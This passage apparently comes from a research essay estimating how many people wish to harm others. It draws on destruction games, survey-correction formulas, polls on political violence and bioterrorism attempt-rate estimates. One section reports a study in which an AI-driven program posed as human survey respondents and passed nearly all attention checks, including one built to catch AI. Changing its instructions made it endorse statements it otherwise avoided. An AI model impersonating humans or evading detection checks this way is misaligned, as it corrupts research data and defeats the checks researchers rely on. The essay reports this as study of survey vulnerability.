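Both teams ran an open and a hidden version. In the open version, a player who lost money knew that the other player had destroyed it. In the hidden version, money could also disappear at random, so the victim couldn't tell whether the other player was to blame. Jeon and Mago give these rates:

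| Game | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Free, over many rounds (share of decisions) | 8.5% | nearly 40% |
| Costly, played once (share of players) | 10% | 25.8% |

The 25.8 per cent figure is safer to apply to a population because it is a share of people. The 40 per cent is a share of decisions, and a minority of players who destroyed in every round could produce it. The two games also had different numbers of rounds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of making destruction costly.

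Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the hidden destruction to pleasure in being nasty. That may be right for some players, but secrecy also lets people who already wish to harm someone do it without the embarrassment of being found out. The possibility that the money would have gone anyway may also ease their conscience. The hidden rate is probably more relevant for estimating misuse, because most offenders hope nobody will identify them.

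Sharing the blame has a similar effect. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied costly destruction among more than 10,000 people, including adolescents and nationally representative samples of adults. Jeon and Mago report that the rate rose from roughly 4 per cent when people decided alone to 13 per cent when they decided in a group. It fell again when others could see each person's choice, or when the group had to discuss its reasons. The 4 per cent figure comes from far more people than most rates in this field, so it deserves more weight.

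Researchers can also use the games to test the questionnaires. In *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample*, Gordon and Birney (2024) had 113 people in Britain play Joy of Destruction and then complete the Spitefulness Scale. Scores predicted whether people paid to destroy anything and, if so, how much they spent. This is better evidence for the scale than its correlations with other questionnaires. But because the game came first, people who had just destroyed a stranger's money may have described themselves as more spiteful as a result.

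### Punishing people who cooperate

Some players punish people who have helped them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project earned every member 0.4 tokens, whether or not they had contributed. If everyone put in all 20, each would earn 32.

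If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each member 24. The three cooperators then have 24 each, and the free rider has 44. The players see one another's contributions and can spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent removes three from the person punished. If a cooperator spends 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider, most people would call it fair. If the free rider spends 5 to take 15 from a cooperator, the free rider ends with 39 and the victim with 9. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, which they define as any punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

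Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Average contributions ranged across cities from 29 to 90 per cent of the tokens, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. Such punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

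Revenge seems to explain a good part of the antisocial punishment. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and players who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had most reason to suspect the generous members. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* also mentions spite and extreme competitiveness as possible motives. In the example above, the free rider gave up 5 tokens but increased their lead over the victim from 20 to 30, which would satisfy someone who cares more about winning than about money. Since revenge and rivalry may account for so much of this behaviour, it is weak evidence of how many people would harm a stranger they had no quarrel with.

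### Rates across many experiments

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, in which people could reduce others' earnings without gaining any money. Participants did so in 29 per cent of the cases where they could (95 per cent interval 27 to 32 per cent). Rates differed greatly between games, and Karakostas and colleagues consider the figures for each type more informative than the overall average. The rates below, from the same paper, are simple averages of the treatments (the separate conditions within the experiments).

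| Type of game | What players can do | Treatments | Share of decisions to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendettas | Take turns to steal from each other at a loss | 16 | 60% |
| Contests | Sabotage or under-report a rival's work | 43 | 48% |
| Coordination games | Strike first, or gang up on one member | 12 | 39% |
| Joy of Destruction | Destroy the money of an equal | 82 | 34% |
| Allocation games | Choose a division that leaves the other worse off | 18 | 25% |
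| Money burning | Destroy money, often after unequal gifts | 129 | 23% |
| Social dilemmas | Punish and counter-punish after a joint project | 46 | 14% |

The rate is about four times as high in vendetta games as in social dilemmas. Zizzo and Oswald's 62.5 per cent is far above the average for money-burning games. Results varied so much, even within a single type of game, that none of these figures can be treated as a fixed rate for people in general.

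The finding that a sizeable minority will destroy other people's money for no financial gain has held up well. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals had exaggerated the effect by favouring striking results, and in some analyses the unpublished studies had higher rates of destruction than the published ones. The behaviour also does not seem to be limited to students in laboratories. Field experiments had rates about 15 percentage points higher, after adjusting for other differences. In rural Namibia, for example, Jeon and Mago report that 32 per cent of herders spent money to reduce another person's income. The rate was 40 per cent in areas with poor grazing and 23 per cent in areas with better grazing.

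The effect of cost is less certain. Charging people to destroy had no reliable effect across all the games, but in the money-burning and Joy of Destruction experiments people destroyed less often when they had to pay. Karakostas and colleagues could only distinguish free from costly destruction, because prices differed too much between studies for a finer comparison.

The evidence on secrecy is also mixed. The rate of destruction was about 15 percentage points lower when other participants or the experimenter could see what a participant did, although this result was only borderline significant. Being seen only by the victim made no reliable difference. The large gap between Abbink and Sadrieh's open and hidden games may therefore not be typical, even though Abbink and Herrmann found a similar one.

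### Motives other than malice

Fear of being attacked accounts for a large share of the destruction in games where both players can attack. Jeon and Mago report a game in which players built up earnings over many rounds and could pay to disable their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and made retaliation impossible. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this option, but nobody used it when only one player had it. In a simpler, single-round game, about half the players struck first if the other could also strike, compared with 4 per cent if the other could not. When the researchers added an option to defend, most of those who had struck chose it.

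One-sided games are therefore a better test of malice, but their results vary. In two other experiments, 15.5 per cent and about 11 per cent of players destroyed money when the victim could do nothing to them. The second had over 400 American participants, who could destroy money for free and were initially told nothing about the victim. Rates between zero and 15.5 per cent are well below the average of 34 per cent for Joy of Destruction. They are also these experiments' closest measure of a wish to harm someone without provocation or threat.

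Envy and dislike of inequality explain less of the destruction than the early money-burning results suggested. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, players who happened to receive less money did not destroy more. Karakostas and colleagues expected disadvantaged players to be more destructive in general but found little support for this. The fairness of the procedure mattered more than the equality of the outcome. Fair procedures reduced the frequency of destruction by around 9 percentage points in the money-burning and Joy of Destruction games.

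A player who makes only one decision in a session may destroy money out of boredom, a wish to do something, or curiosity about what will happen. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a second activity alongside the game significantly reduced destruction. Presenting the money as the group's common property reduced destruction almost to zero. Karakostas and colleagues concede that the wish to do something could inflate the rates in the simplest games, although one experiment that tried to control for it still found destruction. Boredom also can't explain why destruction rates differ between the open and hidden versions of the same simple game, since both are equally dull.

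Some participants may destroy because they think the experimenter wants them to. An experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia gives some evidence against this. People who had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done destroyed the least, at 15.8 per cent. The rate was 29.8 per cent when the other players couldn't identify them but the experimenter could, and 19.4 per cent when nobody could. Karakostas and colleagues did find that people destroyed more when an authority pushed them to, but only about 2 per cent of the treatments involved such pressure.

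Some people may simply like affecting others, whether by helping or harming them. In the Namibian grazing study, 16 per cent of those who destroyed another person's income also gave more than the median amount to a common pool, so it is hard to call them generally malevolent. The victim's identity also matters. In eastern Slovakia, adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them when the victim was Roma as when the victim belonged to their own ethnic group. This discrimination almost disappeared when their peers were peaceful. Rates of harm to anonymous strangers could therefore underestimate how often people would harm members of a group they hate, and overestimate how often they would harm a neighbour.

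These rates are hard to apply to serious harm, mainly because the victims lose so little. Masclet and Rebière found only slightly less destruction when the money was real than when it was imaginary, but the real sums were still small. The money is also often a gift from the experimenter, and across all the games players destroyed money more often when it was a gift than when people had earned it. The rules permit the destruction, so a player breaks no law and risks no punishment outside the game. Even when destruction is this easy, the urge to destroy can be weak. In one experiment, 22 per cent of players destroyed money in the ordinary version of the game, and none did when the players hugged each other first.

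## Correcting survey rates for false, careless and hidden answers

Surveys count some people who say they would like to make others suffer but don't mean it, and miss some who would like to but don't admit it. Experiments avoid part of this problem because they record what people do. But nobody can run an experiment on serious violence, so estimates of how many people want it still depend on what they say.

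Several kinds of error inflate the rates of rare, dark answers. Some respondents click at random to finish quickly and get paid, some pick the most outrageous answer for fun, and others misread a vague question. Pew Research Center (2024) adds that people tend to agree with a statement when it confuses them or they have no opinion. This may have affected the D16 data, where 17 to 21 per cent of respondents gave the dark answer when that meant agreeing, but only 11 to 12 per cent did when it meant disagreeing. The statements also differed in content, so we can't attribute the whole gap to a habit of agreeing.

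### The simplest correction

Suppose that a share *c* of respondents answer carelessly and that each of them has a chance *r* of agreeing, whatever they really think. Everyone else tells the truth. Then:

observed rate = (1 − c) × true rate + c × r

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − c × r) ÷ (1 − c)

In the D16 data, 16.7 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer. Two of the five answers counted as agreement, so someone clicking at random would agree 40 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of respondents did this, they would account for 4 of the 16.7 percentage points. The true rate would then be (16.7 − 4) ÷ 0.9, or about 14 per cent, which is not much lower than the uncorrected rate.

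The error is much worse for a rare trait. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of people really want something terrible, 3 per cent of respondents are careless, and each careless respondent has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. The careless respondents contribute 0.6 percentage points and the truthful ones just under 0.1, so the survey finds about 0.7 per cent. In a population of a billion, that would mean an estimate of about seven million such people when there are really one million. The table shows the results for different true rates, with the 3 and 20 per cent unchanged.

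| True rate | Observed rate | Observed rate as a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.70% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 0.61% | 61 |

A survey of 5,000 people could not reliably distinguish the last two rows, although one true rate is ten times the other. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a rate far too low for a questionnaire to detect. The formula doesn't solve this, because nobody knows *c* precisely enough. If *r* is 20 per cent, an observed rate of 0.7 per cent implies a true rate of 0.3 per cent when 2 per cent of respondents are careless, and zero when 3.5 per cent are.

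Careless answers pull the observed rate towards *r*, so they lower it if the true rate is higher than *r*. *r* can be very small on a long questionnaire. Someone who clicks at random through 16 five-point statements has about a 0.3 per cent chance of averaging 4 or more, so random clicking can't explain why about 3 per cent of people score that high on the Dark Factor website. People answering as a joke might explain it, because picking the worst answer every time guarantees a high score.

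### Support for political violence

Earlier polls had found that between 8 and 40 per cent of Americans supported political violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues argued in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that careless respondents and vague questions accounted for most of that support. A widely used question, developed by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, asks respondents how far their own party would be justified in using violence to advance its goals. Four of the five answers, from "a little" to "a great deal", counted as support, so someone clicking at random would be counted as a supporter 80 per cent of the time. If no one supported violence but 31 per cent of respondents clicked at random, the poll would still find 24.8 per cent support.

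In three experiments, respondents read a short news story about an attack. The first experiment used real cases in which a driver hit supporters of the other party, and the other two used an invented murder in Iowa. The researchers then asked which state the attack had happened in, and counted anyone who got it wrong as disengaged. The table shows how many people called the attack justified when the story gave it a political motive.

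| Experiment | Disengaged share of sample | Disengaged | Engaged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: car attack | 31% | 37.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| 2: murder | 19% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 3: murder, different panel | 19% | 28.3% | 5.9% | 10.1% |

In the second experiment, the disengaged fifth of the sample gave nearly two thirds of the "justified" answers. Among engaged respondents, 99 per cent wanted the killer charged. Engaged respondents were about as forgiving of the same acts whether or not the story included a political motive.

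Vague wording inflated the rate even more than inattention did. In the third experiment, 23 per cent of all respondents and 19 per cent of engaged ones endorsed violence on the general Kalmoe–Mason question. But only 6 per cent of engaged respondents called the specific murder justified, and about 3 per cent said they supported it. Excluding inattentive respondents therefore lowered the rate by 4 points, and naming the act lowered it by at least another 13. Some people who endorse "violence" in general are presumably thinking of a scuffle at a protest. In a fourth experiment, respondents chose a sentence for a man convicted of a political crime. Nearly half thought community service was enough for vandalism, but only 2.6 per cent of engaged respondents thought so for murder.

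Careless answers can also exaggerate correlations, because someone who clicks through one scale without reading it tends to do the same on the next. When the whole sample was counted and the question was general, people with the most aggressive personalities were 82 percentage points more likely to support violence than people with the least aggressive. The gap was 20 points when only engaged respondents were counted and the question was about a specific act. Correlations between sadism and other dark traits could be too high for the same reason.

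Kalmoe and Mason replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that the critique attacked a "straw man". Their book had already shown that support ranged from 1 to 80 per cent depending on the question, with the highest figure for the American Revolution. They also objected to the engagement test, arguing that the state is a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words and that aggressive people are more likely both to miss it and to endorse violence sincerely. If so, excluding people who fail the test removes some of the people a base rate should count. The results give this objection some support. If disengaged respondents had all been guessing between "justified" and "unjustified", about 50 per cent would have chosen "justified". The actual share was well below that, so some of them were probably giving a real opinion.

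In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues pointed to an independent replication that used a different attention check. They had also calculated limits that ignore the disengaged respondents' answers. In the third experiment, the 95 per cent interval for support among engaged respondents was 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. If true support among the disengaged could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, the interval for the whole population widens to 0.9 to 25 per cent. If it is at most 20 per cent, the upper limit drops to 6.9 per cent. These limits answer the objection better than the engagement test does, but they also show that disengaged respondents, a fifth of the sample, can make the estimate very uncertain.

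### Paid panels and jokers

In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that this was an opt-in poll, which often pays people recruited online to take part. Pew Research Center put the same statement to a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and only 3 per cent of adults under 30 agreed.

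If 3 per cent is right, the correction formula implies that false respondents made up about 18 per cent of those in the opt-in sample who said they were under 30, even if every false respondent agreed with the statement. If only half of them agreed, the share would be 36 per cent.

In another opt-in survey, Pew asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those who said they were under 30 claimed to have one, as did 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic. The true share is close to zero. Pew suspects that some people misstate their age or ethnicity to get past screening questions and collect the reward. Online surveys usually find more dark traits among the young, and part of that difference could come from people who only claim to be young.

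Opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods for some purposes, such as forecasting elections, where a few per cent of false answers matter less. They are much riskier for measuring rare traits. For example, the High Chaos group was only 3 to 5 per cent of YouGov's British and American samples, so people answering as a joke could account for much of it.

Westwood and colleagues used a question about shark bites to find respondents who were joking, assuming that any excess over the known rate came from joke answers. They identified 2.7 per cent of their third sample this way. Removing these people, along with those who seemed to be cheering for their party, lowered average support for violence only from 1.42 to 1.39. But joke answers can distort the rate of a rare answer much more than they change an average. If 2.7 per cent of respondents always chose the worst answer, a wish held by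 0.1 per cent of people would appear to be held by 2.8 per cent.

### Answers written by AI

One laboratory saw clear signs of AI-written text in up to 45 per cent of submissions, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Some contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". A person can paste in a chatbot's text to save typing, so these signs don't prove that software completed the whole survey.

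But software can complete whole surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that did this using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gave the model an invented age, education, income and home state. Over 6,000 trials, the program passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

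On the Need for Chaos scale, the program never endorsed two statements, probably because of the model's safety training. AI respondents may therefore lower the measured rate of dark answers, unlike random clickers, who raise it. If a tenth of a sample were AI systems that never agreed with a statement, a true rate of 5 per cent among people would appear as 4.5 per cent. This is weak protection against inflated rates, because Westwood could make the program agree with a simple change to its instructions, and a prankster could do the same.

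Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a single survey is much easier than remaining on a managed panel, where companies track accounts and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to such a panel, and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older, cruder bots.

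The tool correctly classified all 249 surveys in a trial, but Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Cruder detection methods are unreliable. Chetverikov, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), argued that unusual response times don't prove that bots are present. The researchers who had warned about bots accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still consider such studies vulnerable. On present evidence, careless and dishonest humans are a bigger problem than bots on most panels.

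### Shame, self-deception and missing people

People also have reasons to hide cruel wishes. *What is malevolence?* cites research that people with strong dark traits tend to conceal them, and that even these people, on average, rate the traits as more unlikeable than likeable. Others may not recognise the traits in themselves. *What is malevolence?* reports that newer studies find psychopaths have at least partial insight into how others see them. This contradicts Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy and thought they had none. Questionnaires can therefore detect some of these people, but may miss a narcissist who sincerely believes that crushing critics benefits humanity.

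Concealment matters most for common traits, because it can lower the observed rate by no more than the true rate, while careless answers can raise it by several times that amount. If half the people who would like to make others suffer deny it, the corrected 14 per cent becomes 28 per cent. In the example with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the same amount of lying would only lower the observed rate from 0.70 to 0.65 per cent.

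Researchers often test whether shame distorts answers by using a social desirability scale, which measures how far people present themselves as implausibly virtuous. Westwood and colleagues used one and found no sign that social desirability explained their low estimates. This is only weak evidence about sadism, because a person can admit to gossiping or losing their temper, and so score low on the scale, but still hide a wish to torture someone.

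Surveys miss some of the most dangerous people. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a report on a large American survey of political violence, notes that its panel doesn't recruit people without addresses. Household surveys also miss people in prison. These gaps matter most when the measured rate is low. If, for example, a survey found a certain violent wish in 0.1 per cent of people but missed 1 per cent of adults, among whom the rate was 5 per cent, the true rate would be about 0.15 per cent, half as high again. Missing a group of the same size would barely change a rate of 14 per cent.

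### Attention checks and consistency filters

An attention check tells respondents to do something specific, such as choosing "disagree" on a particular line. It catches people who don't read the questions, but not those who read them and answer as a joke, and Westwood's program shows that it no longer catches AI. Questions with known answers, such as the one about submarines, are better at catching jokers and people who say yes to everything. Neither method detects someone who reads carefully and lies about being cruel.

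Consistency filters compare answers that should fit together. In the survey on eternal punishment in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, respondents stated what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, on a later page, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 per cent, which allowed 10 points for bad arithmetic. Respondents also had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age.

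The main result then counted only people who gave three matching answers. A random clicker would agree with creating hell 43 per cent of the time, because three of the seven answers counted as agreement. They would choose "forever" from the 11 lengths of punishment about 9 per cent of the time, and would almost always say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. They would give all three answers about 4 per cent of the time, so random clicking can't explain the 11 to 14 per cent who did so in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. Someone who always chose the highest answer would meet all three conditions, but the researchers would exclude them because the two shares of humanity they gave would add up to 200 per cent.

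A stricter version kept only the 748 of 1,084 respondents who were fluent in the survey's language, gave shares that added up to no more than 100 per cent, and wrote answers that showed serious engagement. The results were similar, though somewhat less punitive. But consistent answers can still merely express disapproval. Filters may also remove sincere but impatient people, as Kalmoe and Mason warned.

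Follow-up questions can help correct survey rates. In a survey by Ryan Kennedy, described in IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people to expand on their answers, and far fewer endorsed political violence than recent polls had suggested. Clear definitions help too. *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence* defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, and asked about specific political aims.

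### Indirect questions

If shame is the main problem, researchers can ask in a way that keeps each person's answer secret. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the two groups average 1.80 and 1.92, about 12 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

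The secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. Measuring a rate of 0.1 per cent to within 0.1 points would take nearly eight million people in each half. Careless answers also do more harm here. People who pick a number at random average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so if a tenth of respondents did this, they would add 5 points to the estimate.

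Randomised response uses a die to hide each person's answer. The respondent rolls it in private, says yes on a 1, says no on a 6, and tells the truth on any other number. If 20 per cent say yes, about 16.7 points come from the die, and the true rate is (20 − 16.7) ÷ 0.667, or 5 per cent. This is the same correction formula with *c* at one third and *r* at one half, but here the researcher knows both numbers because the die sets them. The margin of error with 1,000 people is still almost 4 points. The method also depends on people following the rules, and someone whose true answer is no may refuse to say yes when they roll a 1.

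Both methods can reduce lying about fairly common wishes, such as revenge, but they are of little use for very rare ones. They also can't correct for people who deceive themselves or never take the survey.

### Judging a published rate

A reader can check a published rate in a few steps:

1. Find the exact wording and count how many of the possible answers the researchers treated as agreement. Two out of five gives an *r* of 40 per cent for random clicking, and four out of five gives 80. If the statement doesn't name a specific act, assume that some people had a minor one in mind.
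2. Find out how the researchers recruited people and how many failed the checks. If they don't report this, try values of *c* from 3 to 20 per cent.
3. Multiply *c* by *r*. If the result is close to the published rate or above it, the survey can't show that the true rate is above zero. Otherwise, apply the correction with a low and a high value of *c*, and use the range.
4. Repeat the calculation with jokers, for whom *r* is 100 per cent. Even 1 or 2 per cent of them can produce a striking headline about a rare wish.
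5. Consider who would lie and who was missing. If half of those with the wish would deny it, double the corrected rate, and add a separate estimate for people in prison or without an address.
6. Treat the result as a rate of wishes, since *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* cautions that even people who say they are willing to commit violence may never do so.

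## From wanting harm to attempting it

Wanting to hurt people is thousands of times more common than killing them. *What is malevolence?* reports that 16.7 per cent of respondents in the D16 data, or 167,000 per million, said they would like to make some people suffer. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the American murder rate in 2025 at 4.1 per 100,000 people, or 41 per million. That is about one murder for every 4,000 people who have that wish. The 2025 rate ties for the lowest since the FBI began its estimates in 1936. At the 2020 rate of 6.6 per 100,000, the ratio would be about one to 2,500.

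The comparison with the murder rate is rough, and it mostly exaggerates the gap. Most ways of making someone suffer don't kill them. America's Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2024, including sexual assaults, robberies and minor assaults. That is about one act of violence for every seven people with the wish. The murder rate also covers only one year, while a person can hold the wish for 50. Fifty years at the 2025 rate would mean about 2,000 murders per million people, or one for every 80 people with the wish.

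Many killers may never have had a general wish to make people suffer. UT Austin's *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005) says that, according to police records, a high percentage of killings of men by men result from "trivial" altercations.

### Thoughts of killing

Most people have imagined killing someone. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss asked thousands of people about this, and 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women reported at least one vivid homicidal fantasy, according to a passage from *The American Scholar* reprinted in the Dayton Daily News. UT Austin reports that 375 of the 5,000 people Buss studied were murderers, which is too few to explain such high rates. Because nearly everyone has had such a fantasy, having one tells us almost nothing about who will kill.

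A 2025 survey asked specifically about shooting someone. The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people* reports that just over 7 per cent of American adults, or 19.4 million people, had at some time thought of shooting someone, and just over 3 per cent, or 8.7 million, had done so in the past year. About 14,000 people were murdered by any method that year, so roughly 600 people thought of shooting someone for each person murdered. This comparison is fairer than the one with the D16 because both figures cover the same country and a single year, and because shooting someone is much closer to murder than making them suffer is. Counting people who were shot and survived would narrow the gap further.

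Of those who had ever thought of shooting someone, 8 per cent had taken a gun to a specific place where they might do it. ScienceBlog's *19 Million Americans Have Thought About Shooting Someone* puts this at about 1.5 million people, but the estimate rests on about 40 of the survey's 7,034 respondents, or 0.6 per cent. If 2 per cent of respondents answered at random, with an even chance of saying yes each time, 0.5 per cent of the sample would say yes to both questions by chance. Careless answers could therefore account for most of the 1.5 million. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) also lists possible misreading of the questions among the survey's limitations.

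### What stops people

Someone who wants to do harm still needs a target, a grievance or other motive strong enough to act on, the means, and the patience to carry out a plan. They must also expect to escape punishment, or not care about it.

Most violent wishes are personal. Among people who had thought of shooting someone, 51 per cent had an enemy in mind, 25 per cent someone they didn't know and 14 per cent a government official or employee (respondents could give several answers). *The American Scholar* passage says that by some estimates 90 per cent of murderers believe their victims deserve to die. A person who wants one enemy dead has little use for a weapon that kills at random. The number of people killed by strangers is a better starting point for estimating harm to strangers. Police forces covering 306 million Americans recorded 2,454 such deaths in 2025, or about eight per million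 people, although the FBI includes negligent and justifiable killings in this count.

Making an attack easier can reduce the patience it requires, though it can't give anyone a grievance. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how long people who had already spent a month on a biological attack would keep going. About a third would last three months, a sixth would last six months and a twelfth would last a year, so the share still working is roughly one divided by the number of months. Righetti based this on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and compared it with how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 30 per cent for the share who would last a year. If it is roughly right, a tool that cut the work from twelve months to three would quadruple the number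 of people who finished it.

AI could also make it easier to keep a plan secret. In the Michigan survey, 21 per cent of those who had thought of shooting someone had told another person. Righetti cites two studies in which 21 and 26 per cent of lone attackers had revealed specifics of their plans. Someone who lacks the skills for an attack may have to ask a professional, who could report them. If an AI model can answer instead, that risk disappears, unless the company running it watches for such questions.

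### Estimating attempts from comparable events

Attempts to start an epidemic on purpose are too rare to measure directly. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, therefore estimated their rate from reference classes, which are sets of comparable events that happen often enough to count. Righetti counted something as an attempt only if it involved at least a month of serious, sustained effort, which excludes people who would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good but would never work towards one.

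One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. Among those whose education is known, at least half had a degree, so Righetti attributed 6.5 cases to science and engineering graduates. About 21 million such graduates worldwide have enough money for an attempt, which gives 630 million person-years over 30 years. Dividing 6.5 by 630 million gives about 0.01 attempts per million person-years. The other rates in the table come from the same kind of calculation.

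| Comparable event | Cases | Population | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of biological agents by graduates, 1993–2024 | 6.5 | 21 million graduates | 0.01 |
| Plotters who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, 1970–2024 | 2.5 | 21 million graduates | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 175 million adults on average | 0.0025 |
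| Public mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 158 | 250 million adults | 0.015 |
| All mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 845 | 250 million adults | 0.08 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |

The main text of Righetti's report puts the rate of assassination plots at about 0.1 per million person-years, based on 32 plots in 400 million person-years. This looks like a slip. An average of 175 million adults over some 75 years is about 13 billion person-years, so 32 plots is one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix has the correct figure, which is about 40 times lower than the one in the main text.

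The difference matters because Righetti's final rate for graduates, 0.03, is the midpoint between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected figure, the midpoint would be 0.005. Righetti also judged that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, which implies a rate below 0.008, or below 0.0015 if only public shootings count. However, Righetti argues that the databases miss many attempts, which would favour a higher number.

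### Beliefs and forecasts

Righetti used another method, starting from people's beliefs, and estimated that about 450,000 Americans, or 0.2 per cent of adults, hold views whose extreme versions could justify causing an epidemic. These views include hatred of humanity, radical environmentalism and apocalyptic religion. The estimate is very crude because it is based on comparing online forum sizes and internet searches for these views with those for mainstream movements. Righetti assumed that 2 to 8 per cent of these people hold the extreme version, but allowed for up to four times as many because the underlying views are already extreme.

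To estimate how many of them would act, Righetti looked at other movements. About 185,000 American Muslims say that suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, and around 29 Americans a year joined jihadist groups abroad, or one for every 6,300 supporters. Jihadists carried out about 1.6 attacks a year in the United States, or one for every 115,000 supporters. On the far right, there was one attack or plot a year for every 22,000 people who thought political murder was justified, and one killing for every 650,000. Righetti settled on a range of one in 6,000 to one in 600,000 people making an attempt each year, and assumed that between 10 and 50 per cent of attempts would aim to cause an epidemic.

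The result is about one attempt per decade among 210 million Americans, or roughly 0.0005 per million person-years. Righetti regards this as a lower bound because it leaves out people who act without an ideology. A conversion rate is valid only for the kind of survey question it came from. The far-right calculation uses Westwood and colleagues' estimate, corrected for inattentive respondents, that 2 per cent of Americans supported political murder. If Righetti had used a survey that found 20 per cent, there would seem to be ten times as many supporters, and each would seem a tenth as likely to act. Multiplying that 20 per cent by a rate based on the 2 per cent would overestimate attacks tenfold.

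Forecasters gave much higher numbers. In a survey Righetti helped run, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The typical answers were about one in 100,000 for biologists with laboratory doctorates and one in ten million for people without that expertise. Two people's answers implied one in a thousand. Righetti found some of the figures absurd, suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and treated the results as an upper bound. Treating them that way seems reasonable, because people are bad at telling one in a million from one in a hundred million.

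Righetti's final rates give more weight to the reference classes than to the forecasts:

| Group with enough money for an attempt | People worldwide | Attempts per million person-years (90% interval) | Implied attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.05 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 |

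Biologists get the highest rate because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. Righetti mentions Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks.

The last column, which multiplies each rate by the size of the group, is not in Righetti's report. In the risk model, Righetti applies the rates only to people skilled enough to succeed, who may also be more likely to try. Applied to everyone, the rates imply more than 2.5 serious attempts a year, or about 80 over 30 years. The database has only 13 cases, even though it covers biological agents of any kind. Either most attempts leave no public record or the rates for the two larger groups are too high. The appendix supports the second explanation, because the best guess there for non-experts is 0.001 per million a year, one-thirtieth of the final rate for graduates.

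### When there are no recorded events

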